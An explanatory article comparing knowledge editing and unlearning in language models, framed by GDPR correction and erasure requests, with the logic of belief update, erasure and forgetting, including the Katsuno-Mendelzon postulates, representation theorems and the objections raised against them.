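# Editing and unlearning in language models compared with Katsuno-Mendelzon update

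## Editing, unlearning and the question of minimal change

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning change a language model after its training has finished. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Editing gives the model a new answer to some question, unlearning removes an answer, and both are supposed to leave everything else unchanged. Logicians have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. They ask how a body of knowledge should change when a new statement must be added or an old one removed, and their standard answer is that it should change as little as possible.

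A developer might receive three requests. The first is to update an answer that is out of date. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026 (Lawless, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). A language model trained on older text will still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked who the prime minister is, and the developer wants it to answer "Andy Burnham".

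Another request comes from a woman who was born in York but whose birthplace a chatbot gives as Leeds. The answer was wrong from the start, not made outdated by a change in the world. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about themselves. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which the privacy group filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said it could block it only by blocking everything else about him.

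The last request comes from a private person who wants his address and telephone number removed. Both are correct, but he does not want a chatbot to give them out. Article 17 of the GDPR covers erasure, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EU's joint board of privacy regulators, lists it among the rights people exercise most often. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people may be able to ask for personal information to stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The company thus frames the request in terms of the system's output, whatever may remain inside the system.

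With a database, any of these jobs takes a minute: find the row, overwrite or delete it. A language model has no such row.

### Weights, and how developers change them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times that of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Numbers called weights or parameters, typically billions of them, determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights with an algorithm that runs through a huge body of text, measures how improbable the model made each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make such tokens more probable.

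No one stores the sentence "Keir Starmer is prime minister" at any point in this process. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models in the dark* that a trained network holds personal data only implicitly, in its parameters, and that nobody has a reliable way to find what it holds about a given person. They add that a network may fail to memorise parts of its training data and may produce claims that were never in it, so inspecting the data does not show what the network holds.

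The obvious remedy is to correct the training text and retrain the model from scratch. Grasshoff and colleagues report that experts widely regard full retraining as the most faithful way to comply with the GDPR, but also as very expensive. According to their account, some scholars hold that Article 17 entitles a person to demand retraining, while the French data protection authority accepts that the cost may justify a refusal. A cheaper option is to leave the weights unchanged and filter prompts or responses. This is common practice, but the data remain in the model and users have found ways around such filters.

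Fine-tuning lies between these extremes. It continues training from the existing weights on a small set of chosen examples. A developer could fine-tune a model on the sentence "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham" until the model gives it a high probability. But the same weights also help produce answers about France, Manchester and long division, so fine-tuning can change those answers too.

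Knowledge editing tries to be more selective. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the object. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii) to (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya). The new triple is false, which is normal in this field because most test sets use invented changes. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), researchers in practice change the output for one prompt from an undesired answer to a desired one, usually by altering weights, and hope that the outputs for other prompts will also be right.

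Unlearning has a cleaner definition, at least in theory. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as running the original training procedure on the retain set alone, which produces the retain-only model. Developers would hardly need unlearning methods if this retraining were practical. Because it isn't, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use a looser goal, that the network should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve all other content. Many different networks could meet this goal, so it is a less definite target than the retain-only model. Qiu and colleagues also note that an edit specifies a new answer, whereas unlearning removes information without necessarily replacing it.

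### Possible worlds

Logicians describe the meaning of a body of knowledge by the ways things could be if it is correct. Take two basic statements, "Burnham is prime minister" and "Burnham is mayor of Greater Manchester", a post he held until recently, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026). Each can be true or false, so there are four combinations: he holds both offices, only the premiership, only the mayoralty, or neither. Each combination is a possible world, an assignment of true or false to every basic statement. The number of worlds doubles with each statement added, so twenty statements give more than a million.

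A body of knowledge then corresponds to the set of worlds consistent with it. Someone who is sure that Burnham is mayor and not prime minister has one world left, while someone who is sure only that he is not prime minister has two. The wording of the beliefs does not matter, because sentences with the same meaning are true in the same worlds.

Now suppose that the first person hears of the handover. Two worlds fit the news. In one, Burnham is both prime minister and mayor of Greater Manchester, which is one change from the world where he is only mayor. In the other, he is only prime minister, which is two changes away. Counting changes therefore favours the first world, which is wrong. Adding the rule that nobody holds both offices to the body of knowledge excludes that world and makes the correct one the nearest that fits. So "as little as possible" has a definite meaning only once someone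 has said which rules stay fixed and how to measure distance between worlds.

Sometimes no measure of distance helps to choose among the possible changes. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, Canadian, or from some other country, and the request does not determine which. A denial that gives no replacement raises the same difficulty. If the prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places, and there would be little reason to prefer one of them.

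The word "model" has two meanings in this subject. To a logician, a model of a sentence is a possible world in which the sentence is true, while to an engineer the model is the network. Using "possible world" for the first and "language model" for the second avoids confusion.

### The list that nobody can write

The three requests have the same form. A change request consists of three lists of behaviours: those to add, those to remove and those to keep. Here, a behaviour is an input paired with either the system's output for it or the system's probabilities over outputs.

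| Request | Add | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prime minister | "Who is the UK's prime minister?" with "Andy Burnham" | The same question with "Keir Starmer" | "Who was the UK's prime minister in 2025?" with "Keir Starmer", and everything else |
| Wrong birthplace | A question about her birthplace with "York" | The same question with "Leeds" | Her profession, the population of Leeds, and everything else |
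| Private details | Nothing in particular | Any prompt with his address or telephone number | Other people's published addresses, and everything else |

Even the first two lists are longer than they look, because users can phrase a question in many ways and a new fact has consequences. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) describes an edited language model that names the new prime minister correctly but then fails on a question about the prime minister's wife. The number of people who have held the office since 2016 also has to change from six to seven, although a question about it need not mention Burnham or Starmer.

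The keep list is even harder to write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts, and a developer wants the old behaviour on nearly all the sensible ones. The developer can't just list the exceptions and treat the rest as safe, because that would require first working out every consequence of the change. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point about unlearning in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, writing that the forget set is finite but what the language model should retain "cannot be enumerated".

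One of their tasks was to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, which they broke down into 25 facts. They then asked it questions related to the target facts by subject, form or wording. Some were about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Others copied the form of a forbidden question, asking how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, or reused a word from it, asking the depth of the Challenger Deep. One asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L. Five of the six unlearning methods made it fail this question when the training data came from an older collection, in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. One altered model answered C, another E, and a third repeated the word "Answer". On questions about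 the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, accuracy fell from 44% to between 0 and 16%, depending on the method.

Better examples of what to keep made a large difference. When Peleg and colleagues trained on their own collection, which includes such neighbouring questions, five of the six methods retained more. The weakest of them on the older data, GradDiff, rose from 23.8% to 45.2% on the retained questions, against 51.1% for the untouched network. The test questions did not appear in the training data, so a well-chosen sample of the keep list evidently protects some behaviour outside the sample. It may not protect the kinds of question that nobody thought to include.

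Editing researchers also use a limited sample to represent everything an edit should leave unchanged. Ren and colleagues define "locality" as the share of unrelated prompts on which the answer stays the same after an edit, so anyone who measures it has to choose those prompts. According to *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing across subject areas, current methods that try to preserve a network's structure use arbitrary bodies of text such as Wikipedia to represent the knowledge they protect.

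### Minimal change

Logicians face the same endless keep list, and they replace it with a rule: retain as much of the old body of knowledge as the request allows. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, find forerunners of this principle of minimal change in the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), whose initials gave the AGM theory its name, provided the standard formal version in *On the logic of theory change*. Their theory starts from a set of sentences that already contains all its own logical consequences. To remove a sentence, one looks for the largest subsets that no longer imply it. Keeping just one of these subsets would lose the least, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that this policy has implausible properties. In terms of possible worlds, it admits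 exactly one new world in which the removed sentence is false. Suppose that someone gives up the belief that a woman comes from Leeds in this way, and then learns that she does not. Only that one world remains, so the believer now has a settled opinion on every question the language can express, including where she does come from. The AGM theory avoids this by selecting the best of the largest subsets and keeping only what they have in common. To add a sentence that conflicts with old beliefs, it first removes the sentence's denial by the same method and then adds the sentence. The AGM theory therefore qualified minimal change from the beginning, by allowing extra beliefs to be given up so that the believer does not acquire groundless opinions.

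AGM theory suits the birthplace request, where new information corrects a belief about an unchanged world. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon described a separate operation, called update, for cases like the prime minister's, where the world has changed. The request about private details fits neither pattern well, because the address is still correct and no new information contradicts it.

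All these operations work directly on what a body of knowledge means. A developer who edits or unlearns has to change the weights instead, where one number contributes to many behaviours and many different settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Ren and colleagues find that editing weights consistently harms core abilities such as reasoning, while *Moir* reports large-scale editing without such harm in three model families. The dispute is over whether a developer can add and remove the behaviours on the first two lists while preserving those on the third, which nobody can write out.

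## Katsuno-Mendelzon update and erasure

Suppose someone knows that exactly one of two objects, A and B, is on a table, and then adds the sentence "B is on the table" to that knowledge. Whether A must now be off the table depends on where the sentence came from.

Suppose a friend looks into the room and reports that B is on the table. Under revision, we conclude that A is off the table, because nothing has moved and only one object was there. Suppose instead that nobody looks, and someone sends in a robot with orders to put B on the table. If B was already there, the robot does nothing and A is off the table. If A was there, both are now on the table. Under update, we therefore know that B is on the table but not whether A is.

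Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that no single set of rules could cover both update and revision. In their example of update, a robot puts a book on the floor. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008) retell this example in *Compositional Belief Update*. The version with a table comes from Creignou, Ktari and Papini, in *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*. Update also covers ordinary database entries, such as a 5% raise in Joe's salary.

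There are four possible worlds: only A is on the table, only B is, both are, or neither is. The person starts with two of them, "only A" and "only B". Revision selects the worlds with B on the table that are nearest to this set as a whole. "Only B" is already in the set, so it is the only world selected. Update selects the nearest worlds with B on the table separately for each starting world. "Only B" stays as it is. From "only A", the nearest such world is "both", which is one change away, while "only B" is two changes away. The result of update therefore contains "only B" and "both".

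### The nine postulates

Katsuno and Mendelzon listed postulates, which are conditions that every acceptable update operation must satisfy, but left open which operation to use.

K stands for the old body of knowledge, p and q for sentences, and K ⋄ p for the result of updating K by p. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". K ⊨ p means that K implies p, that is, p is true in every world that fits K, and ≡ joins two expressions with the same meaning. An expression is satisfiable if at least one world fits it, and K is complete if exactly one world fits it.

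| Group | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success (U1) | K ⋄ p ⊨ p | The new fact holds afterwards. |
| No needless change (U2) | If K ⊨ p, then K ⋄ p ≡ K | A fact that K already implies changes nothing. |
| Consistency (U3) | If K and p are satisfiable, then so is K ⋄ p | Consistent knowledge and a consistent new fact give a consistent result. |
| Syntax irrelevance (U4) | If K<sub>1</sub> ≡ K<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> ≡ p<sub>2</sub>, then K<sub>1</sub> ⋄ p<sub>1</sub> ≡ K<sub>2</sub> ⋄ p<sub>2</sub> | Rewording the old knowledge or the new fact makes no difference. |
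| Agreement between related changes (U5) | (K ⋄ p) ∧ q ⊨ K ⋄ (p ∧ q) | Any result of p that also satisfies q is a result of "p and q". |
| Agreement (U6) | If K ⋄ p ⊨ q and K ⋄ q ⊨ p, then K ⋄ p ≡ K ⋄ q | Two changes that each guarantee the other have the same result. |
| Agreement (U7) | If K is complete, then (K ⋄ p) ∧ (K ⋄ q) ⊨ K ⋄ (p ∨ q) | From a single world, whatever results from p and also from q results from "p or q". |
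| Agreement (U9) | If K is complete and (K ⋄ p) ∧ q is satisfiable, then K ⋄ (p ∧ q) ⊨ (K ⋄ p) ∧ q | From a single world, if some results of p satisfy q, then "p and q" has no results besides those. |
| World-by-world treatment (U8) | (K<sub>1</sub> ∨ K<sub>2</sub>) ⋄ p ≡ (K<sub>1</sub> ⋄ p) ∨ (K<sub>2</sub> ⋄ p) | Updating "K<sub>1</sub> or K<sub>2</sub>" is the same as updating each and joining the results with "or". |

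The four agreement postulates all hold for the nearest café. If the nearest café also sells books, it is the nearest café that sells books (U5). If several cafés tie for nearest and some of them sell books, the nearest cafés that sell books are all among the tied ones (U9). A place that is both the nearest café and the nearest bookshop is the nearest place of either kind (U7). If all the nearest cafés sell books and all the nearest bookshops serve coffee, the nearest cafés and the nearest bookshops are the same places (U6). Creignou, Haret and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Results for Belief Update in Closed Fragments of Propositional Logic* that U6 and U7 are redundant once U9 is included.

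U8 separates update from revision. In place of U2, revision has a stronger rule: if the new fact p is consistent with K, the result is K ∧ p. Because of this rule, the friend's report leads to the conclusion that A is off the table. The table example also proves that no operation can satisfy this rule, U3 and U8 together. If the possible states are "only A" and "only B", and we add that B is on the table, the revision rule leaves "only B". By U8, the result must include whatever "only A" turns into, so "only A" can turn only into "only B". If the possible states are instead "only A" and "both", adding the same sentence leaves "both", so "only A" can turn only into "both". These requirements conflict unless "only A" turns into nothing, which U3 rules out.

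The two operations also differ when the existing knowledge is contradictory. Revision can repair it, provided that the new fact is consistent. Update cannot, as Creignou and colleagues point out. It changes each possible world in which the existing knowledge is true, and contradictory knowledge is true in none.

### The nearest worlds

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that every operation satisfying the postulates works by ranking worlds as nearer or farther, even though the postulates don't refer to distance.

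Give each world w its own ranking of all the worlds, and write u ≤<sub>w</sub> v if u is at least as near to w as v is. The ranking has to be transitive: if u is at least as near as v, and v as x, then u is at least as near as x. It also has to be faithful, which means that w is strictly nearer to itself than any other world is. Write [p] for the set of worlds where p is true, and min<sub>≤w</sub> [p] for the members of that set to which no other member is strictly preferable. Then:

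[K ⋄ p] = ⋃<sub>w ∈ [K]</sub> min<sub>≤w</sub> [p]

For each old world, the formula selects the nearest worlds in which the new fact is true, and the result is the set of all worlds selected. By the representation theorem, an operation satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when some family of faithful rankings produces it by this formula. It satisfies U1 to U9 exactly when those rankings can be total, meaning that for any two worlds, either one is nearer or they tie. Without U9, a ranking may leave some pairs of worlds incomparable.

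Revision has a matching theorem, which uses one ranking for K as a whole instead of one for each world. If K fits only one world, revision and update give the same result. The friend's report and the robot's errand led to different conclusions only because the person was unsure at first which object was on the table.

The theorem leaves open which rankings to use. Two standard choices rank worlds by the basic statements on which they differ from a given world. Forbus's operator, which comes from work on reasoning about physical systems, counts these differences, and the world with the fewest is nearest. Under Winslett's operator, one world is nearer than another only if its differences are a proper subset of the other's.

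An example with three objects and an empty table shows where Forbus's and Winslett's operators diverge. Suppose that the robot may produce any of three arrangements: A alone, B alone, or A with C. Forbus's operator counts changes. The first two arrangements take one change each and the third takes two, so the result is "A alone or B alone". Winslett's operator compares sets of changes by inclusion and gives the same result, because {A} is a proper subset of {A, C}. If the request also rules out A alone, two arrangements remain: B alone and A with C. Forbus's operator selects B alone, but Winslett's keeps both, because neither {B} nor {A, C} is a subset of the other. With Winslett's operator, the stricter request has brought back an arrangement that the looser one excluded, which U9 forbids. Forbus's operator satisfies all nine postulates, while Winslett's satisfies U1 to U8 and fails U9.

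That is an advantage of counting, but counting requires assuming that moving any one object is a smaller change than moving any other two. Winslett's comparison does not require this assumption. In the change of prime minister, though, both methods leave Burnham in both offices unless a fixed rule forbids it.

The postulates also allow very poor rankings. Creignou, Haret and colleagues describe the "drastic" distance, which is 0 from a world to itself and 1 to every other world. The operator it produces satisfies U1 to U9. Suppose someone is certain that only A is on the table and sends the robot to put B there. Under the drastic distance, "both" and "only B" are equally near, so the person must give up the belief that A is on the table, along with every other belief about the room that the new fact does not imply. An operator can therefore satisfy all nine postulates and still lose almost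 everything whenever the old world does not fit the new fact. U1 to U9 require only that the ranking be faithful and total, so how much an update preserves depends on which ranking is chosen.

The language must also be able to express the result of an update. Full propositional logic, with "and", "or" and "not", can describe any set of worlds over a finite list of basic statements. Many practical systems use less expressive languages, such as Horn rules, which have the form "if these things hold, so does that" or "these things do not all hold". If two worlds fit a set of Horn rules, so does the world where the only true basic statements are those true in both. Suppose that all three objects are on the table and the robot must leave at most one. Winslett's and Forbus's operators both give "A alone, B alone or C alone". Any set of Horn rules that admits those three worlds also admits the empty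 table, so Horn rules cannot express the correct result. Creignou and colleagues (2026) recover a representation theorem for such languages by allowing only rankings whose results the language can express. They also had to adapt U7 and U8 and exclude circular rankings, in which one world is nearer than a second, the second nearer than a third and the third nearer than the first. With Horn rules, such a ranking can satisfy the original postulates because no Horn formula picks out just those three worlds.

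### Erasure

Katsuno and Mendelzon also introduced an operation for removing a belief when the world may have changed. Erasing p from K keeps every world that fits K and adds, for each of them, the nearest worlds where p is false. Writing ⊖ for erasure, this gives an identity that builds it from update:

K ⊖ p ≡ K ∨ (K ⋄ ¬p)

Erasure keeps the old worlds, so the result implies ¬p only if K already did. If K implied p, the person now suspends judgement on p. Another identity expresses update in terms of erasure: K ⋄ p ≡ (K ⊖ ¬p) ∧ p. Updating by p is the same as erasing ¬p and then adding p. AGM theory connects contraction and revision in the same way.

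In the table example, the person knows that exactly one of A and B is on the table and has to remove "B is on the table". Contraction leaves K unchanged because K does not imply that B is there. Erasure keeps the worlds in K and adds the nearest world without B to each of them. For "only A", that is "only A" itself, and for "only B", it is the empty table. The result contains "only A", "only B" and "neither", so the person now knows only that A and B are not both on the table.

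Creignou, Ktari and Papini explain this case with a robot that has been told to make sure B is not on the table. But if the robot reliably carries out the order, B is off the table, and the right operation is an update by "B is not on the table". That update leaves "only A" and "neither", whereas their formal result also contains "only B". The story would fit erasure better if the robot only might have been sent in, or might have failed. Their general description does include this uncertainty, since it says the world may have changed in such a way that the belief is no longer true.

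| Operation on "exactly one object is on the table" | Worlds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contraction by "B is on the table" | Only A, only B |
| Erasure of "B is on the table" | Only A, only B, neither |
| Update by "B is not on the table" | Only A, neither |

The postulates for erasure parallel those for update. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed E1 to E5 and E8, and Creignou, Ktari and Papini added the other four in 2024.

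| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | K ⊨ K ⊖ p | Erasure adds no beliefs. |
| E2 | If K ⊨ ¬p, then K ⊖ p ≡ K | If K already denies p, nothing changes. |
| E3 | If K is satisfiable and p is not a tautology, then K ⊖ p does not imply p | The belief really goes, unless it is true in every world. |
| E4 | If K<sub>1</sub> ≡ K<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> ≡ p<sub>2</sub>, then K<sub>1</sub> ⊖ p<sub>1</sub> ≡ K<sub>2</sub> ⊖ p<sub>2</sub> | Wording makes no difference. |
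| E5 | (K ⊖ p) ∧ p ⊨ K | Adding p back restores everything in K. |
| E6 | K ⊖ (p ∧ q) ⊨ (K ⊖ p) ∨ (K ⊖ q) | Erasing "p and q" admits no world that erasing p or erasing q would not admit. |
| E7 | If K is complete and K ⊖ (p ∧ q) does not imply p, then K ⊖ p ⊨ K ⊖ (p ∧ q) | From a single world, if erasing "p and q" removes p, it admits every world that erasing p would admit. |
| E8 | (K<sub>1</sub> ∨ K<sub>2</sub>) ⊖ p ≡ (K<sub>1</sub> ⊖ p) ∨ (K<sub>2</sub> ⊖ p) | Erasure treats each old world separately. |
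| E9 | If K ⊨ p ∧ q, K ⊖ p ⊨ K ∨ ¬q and K ⊖ q ⊨ K ∨ ¬p, then K ⊖ p ≡ K ⊖ q | If every world that either erasure adds makes both p and q false, the two erasures have the same result. |
| E10 | If K is complete, then (K ⊖ p) ∧ (K ⊖ q) ⊨ K ⊖ (p ∨ q) | From a single world, whatever both erasures admit, erasing "p or q" admits too. |

Erasure differs from contraction in E2. Contraction leaves K unchanged whenever K does not imply p, while erasure leaves K unchanged only when K implies that p is false. Erasure therefore also changes K when the person regards p as merely possible, as in the table example.

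The six original postulates were too weak for a representation theorem, and for three decades erasure lacked one. Creignou, Ktari and Papini proved two. An erasure operation satisfies E1 to E8 exactly when some family of faithful total rankings produces it by this formula:

[K ⊖ p] = [K] ∪ ⋃<sub>w ∈ [K]</sub> min<sub>≤w</sub> [¬p]

An erasure operator satisfies E1 to E6 and E8 to E10 exactly when it can be defined by faithful partial rankings. Moving from total to partial rankings therefore replaces E7 with the weaker E9 and E10. Erasure based on Forbus's counting uses total rankings, while erasure based on Winslett's inclusion uses partial rankings and fails E7.

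Their proof recovers the ranking from the operation's results alone. To determine which of two worlds, u and v, is nearer to w, they start with someone certain of w and erase the belief that the actual world is neither u nor v. Erasure has to admit at least one of the two. If it admits only u, then u is nearer; if it admits both, the two worlds tie. E6 and E7 guarantee that these pairwise comparisons fit together into one ranking.

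### Forgetting a variable

Logicians call a more thorough kind of removal "forgetting", an idea that goes back to George Boole in 1854. In *Forgetting and Update*, Nayak, Chen and Lin contrast it with erasure using the nursery rhyme about Cock Robin. Erasure applies when someone can no longer support the belief that the cook killed Cock Robin, while forgetting applies when their language no longer has the concept of killing.

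Forgetting a basic statement b means writing K out twice, once with "true" in place of b and once with "false", and joining the two versions with "or". The result allows every world that fits K, plus every world that differs from one of those only on b. Suppose K is "exactly one of A and B is on the table" and the statement to forget is "B is on the table". The world with only A adds the world with both, and the world with only B adds the world with neither. All four worlds are now possible, so nothing is left of the original knowledge, whose whole content was a connection between A and B. Erasure kept the belief that A and B are not both on the table.

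Nayak and colleagues prove that the operations are nevertheless closely related. Forgetting b gives the same result as updating by b, updating separately by ¬b, and joining the two results with "or". Erasing b, erasing ¬b and joining those results also comes to the same thing. In the other direction, updating by b is forgetting b and then adding it:

K ⋄ b ≡ (forget b in K) ∧ b

This holds for Winslett's operator and for Forbus's. When a request concerns one basic statement, the nearest fitting world is always the twin, so counting and inclusion give the same result. It fails for the drastic distance, under which the twin is no nearer than any other fitting world. Nayak and colleagues show that the equivalence depends only on the rankings being faithful and the twin being strictly nearer than every other world with the required value of b. Their result covers only basic statements. They leave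 open whether forgetting a compound sentence makes sense at all, since it would seem to mean removing several basic statements from the language at once.

### Objections and replies

Herzig and Rifi's *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (1999) compared ten update operators from the literature with the postulates and found that most of the operators violated most of the postulates. They mainly blamed the postulates and thought only one of the violated ones was desirable. They judged only two of the ten operators satisfactory. According to Delgrande and colleagues, Herzig and Rifi rejected U2, U5 and U6, considered U7 unimportant, and kept U1, U3, U4 and U8. Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* gives much the same list of uncontroversial postulates, with some hesitation about U4.

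The standard case against U2 is a coin toss. Someone knows that a coin shows heads, and then somebody else tosses it out of sight. The coin now shows heads or tails, so one might update by "heads or tails". But the old knowledge already implies that sentence, so U2 requires that nothing change, and the person remains certain of heads.

Lang's account of update suggests a reply. He reads an update by p as an order to a robot to look at the world and make p true, without reporting back. Under U2, the robot must do nothing if p is already true, so "make it true that the coin shows heads or tails" is an order to do nothing, and a toss is a different action. Lang also proves that an action can be an update under some operator satisfying U1 to U8 if and only if it is possible in every world and leads only to worlds that repeating it would leave unchanged. A coin toss fails the second condition,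 because a second toss can turn the coin over. Forgetting the statement "the coin shows heads" gives the right result for a toss. The reply keeps U2 by limiting what update is used for, which excludes the many ordinary events that resemble coin tosses.

Herzig and Rifi also argue that update should not turn "or" into "one or the other but not both". Suppose the table is empty and the robot has orders to put at least one of A and B on it. Winslett's and Forbus's operators both exclude the outcome where both objects are on the table, because it takes an unnecessary change. The person therefore concludes that exactly one object is on the table, even though the order allowed both. Herzig and Rifi take this as further evidence against two of the postulates.

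Several authors have repaired this by changing the operator. Winslett's later "standard semantics" lets every basic statement that occurs in the request vary freely, as long as the request is satisfied, and holds all the others fixed, which gives "at least one". Doherty, in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, generalises Winslett's original operator to handle such requests too. This kind of repair can violate U4. "B is on the table, and A either is or is not" means the same as "B is on the table", but it mentions A, so under the standard semantics the person would lose any belief about A. Lang describes variants that avoid the problem by freeing only the statements that affect the meaning of the request. Operators of this family are also easier to compute with. Checking whether a conclusion follows from an update is about as hard as ordinary logical inference (coNP-complete),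 while for Winslett's original operator it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy (Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete). They still violate U2, because if A is already on the table and the request is to have at least one object there, they allow for A having been replaced by B.

Boutilier, in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, asks where the rankings come from. People can more easily judge which events are likely and what those events do than how near one complete state of the world is to another. Boutilier therefore splits update into two steps. The first explains the new fact by the most plausible event that could have caused it, and the second predicts what else that event would have changed. In his example, Fred earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance, and a new database entry puts his salary at $50,000. In Purchasing, the most likely cause is a raise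 without a promotion, but in Finance a raise of that size usually comes with a promotion. The updated database should therefore record that Fred has his old grade if he is in Purchasing and the next grade up if he is in Finance. Counting differences between states would instead leave his grade unchanged in both cases.

Boutilier's account is more of a foundation for the theory than a refutation. He shows that a ranking of events produces a ranking of worlds, and that with two further assumptions the resulting operation satisfies the Katsuno-Mendelzon postulates. He doubts that those assumptions are always reasonable, particularly when the outcome of an action also provides information about the world.

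Lang uses that last point to object to U8. In Lang's example, exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and then someone sees Bob walk out. The office must now be empty, but updating by "Bob is not in the office" does not give this result. The update empties the office in the world where only Bob was there and leaves the world where only Alice was there unchanged, so Alice's whereabouts remain unknown. Seeing Bob leave shows that he had been inside and Alice had not, but U8 updates every old world and gives no way to discard one because of later evidence. The same would happen to someone who watched the robot lift B off the table. Lang concludes that the new fact in an update is the effect of an action and never an observation, despite the usual talk of "changing worlds". Boutilier (1995) argues in *Generalized Update* that routine belief change involves elements of both revision and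 update, and combines them in one model.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, trace the difficulty to the timing of events. They represent beliefs about whole histories and ask which assumptions about histories make beliefs change as the update postulates require. One is that unusual events happen as late as possible, so update always explains a new fact by a recent change. Another of Lang's examples shows how this can go wrong. On Monday, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob the mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday, we learn that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday, that Charles now heads mathematics. The sensible conclusion is that Bob resigned and Alice is still in her post. Update does not rule out that Alice resigned and Charles then replaced Bob, even though there is no reason to suppose a second change on Wednesday.

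Revision can handle the case if every statement carries a date. If Bob stops heading mathematics on Tuesday, "Bob heads mathematics" becomes false, but "Bob headed mathematics on Monday" is still true. Friedman and Halpern therefore argue that revision requires the truth of each statement to stay fixed, but allows the world to change. When they rewrite an update problem with dated statements, it very nearly satisfies the AGM postulates for revision. It lacks only a total ranking, which some versions of revision don't require either. Much of the contrast between update and revision is then a difference in how people describe what happened.

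Dates do not help with changes that nobody can undo. Friedman and Halpern mention death and a broken glass vase, which neither revision nor update can handle as the postulates stand. For update, the problem is U3. Someone who knows that the vase is in pieces and updates by "the vase is whole" must arrive at some world with a whole vase, even if it cannot be repaired. In Lang's terms, U3 assumes that the robot can carry out any consistent order in any world. Boutilier's model drops that assumption. If there is even one world the person considers possible from which no event could have produced the new fact, the update has no result.

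## Stating a change as cases to accept and cases to reject

The postulates for update and erasure take a sentence as input, but a change request is a list of cases. Someone can often recognise a wrong case without knowing which sentence would correct it. Ribeiro, Guimarães and Ozaki (2021), in *Revising Ontologies via Models*, describe a university system that lists Mary as teaching two courses, artificial intelligence and description logic. A user who knows that the description logic entry is a mistake may be unable to write the correction in the system's formal language. The user could still fill in a form with a timetable in which Mary teaches only artificial intelligence, and ask the system to allow it.

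That timetable is a possible world, and the system has to change its knowledge so that this world fits. This is easy in full propositional logic over a finite list of basic statements, where adding or removing one world need not affect any other. Difficulties arise in languages that cannot describe every set of worlds.

### Eviction and reception

*Finite Based Contraction and Expansion via Models* (Guimarães, Ozaki and Ribeiro, 2023) calls removing worlds eviction and adding worlds reception. Both operations start from a finite set of sentences and must end with one, because a reasoner with limited memory cannot store an infinite set. A set of worlds is representable if some finite set of sentences is true in exactly those worlds.

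[K] is the set of worlds that fit the old knowledge K, M is the set of worlds in the request, and [K] \ M is the set of worlds in [K] that are not in M. E is the result of evicting M from K, and R is the result of receiving M into K.

| | Eviction | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No world in M fits E. | Every world in M fits R. |
| One direction only | Inclusion: [E] ⊆ [K]. No new worlds come in. | Persistence: [K] ⊆ [R]. No old worlds go out. |
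| Minimal change | Finite retainment: if [E] ⊂ N ⊆ [K] \ M, then N is not representable. | Finite temperance: if [K] ∪ M ⊆ N ⊂ [R], then N is not representable. |
| Uniformity | If two requests have the same closest representable sets, they have the same result. | The same. |

Finite retainment lets an eviction drop worlds beyond those requested only if no finite description could keep them along with everything else that was kept. Guimarães and colleagues prove that an operation satisfies the eviction postulates exactly when it selects one of the largest representable subsets of [K] \ M. The same holds for reception, with the smallest representable sets that contain both [K] and M. Both theorems assume that such sets exist.

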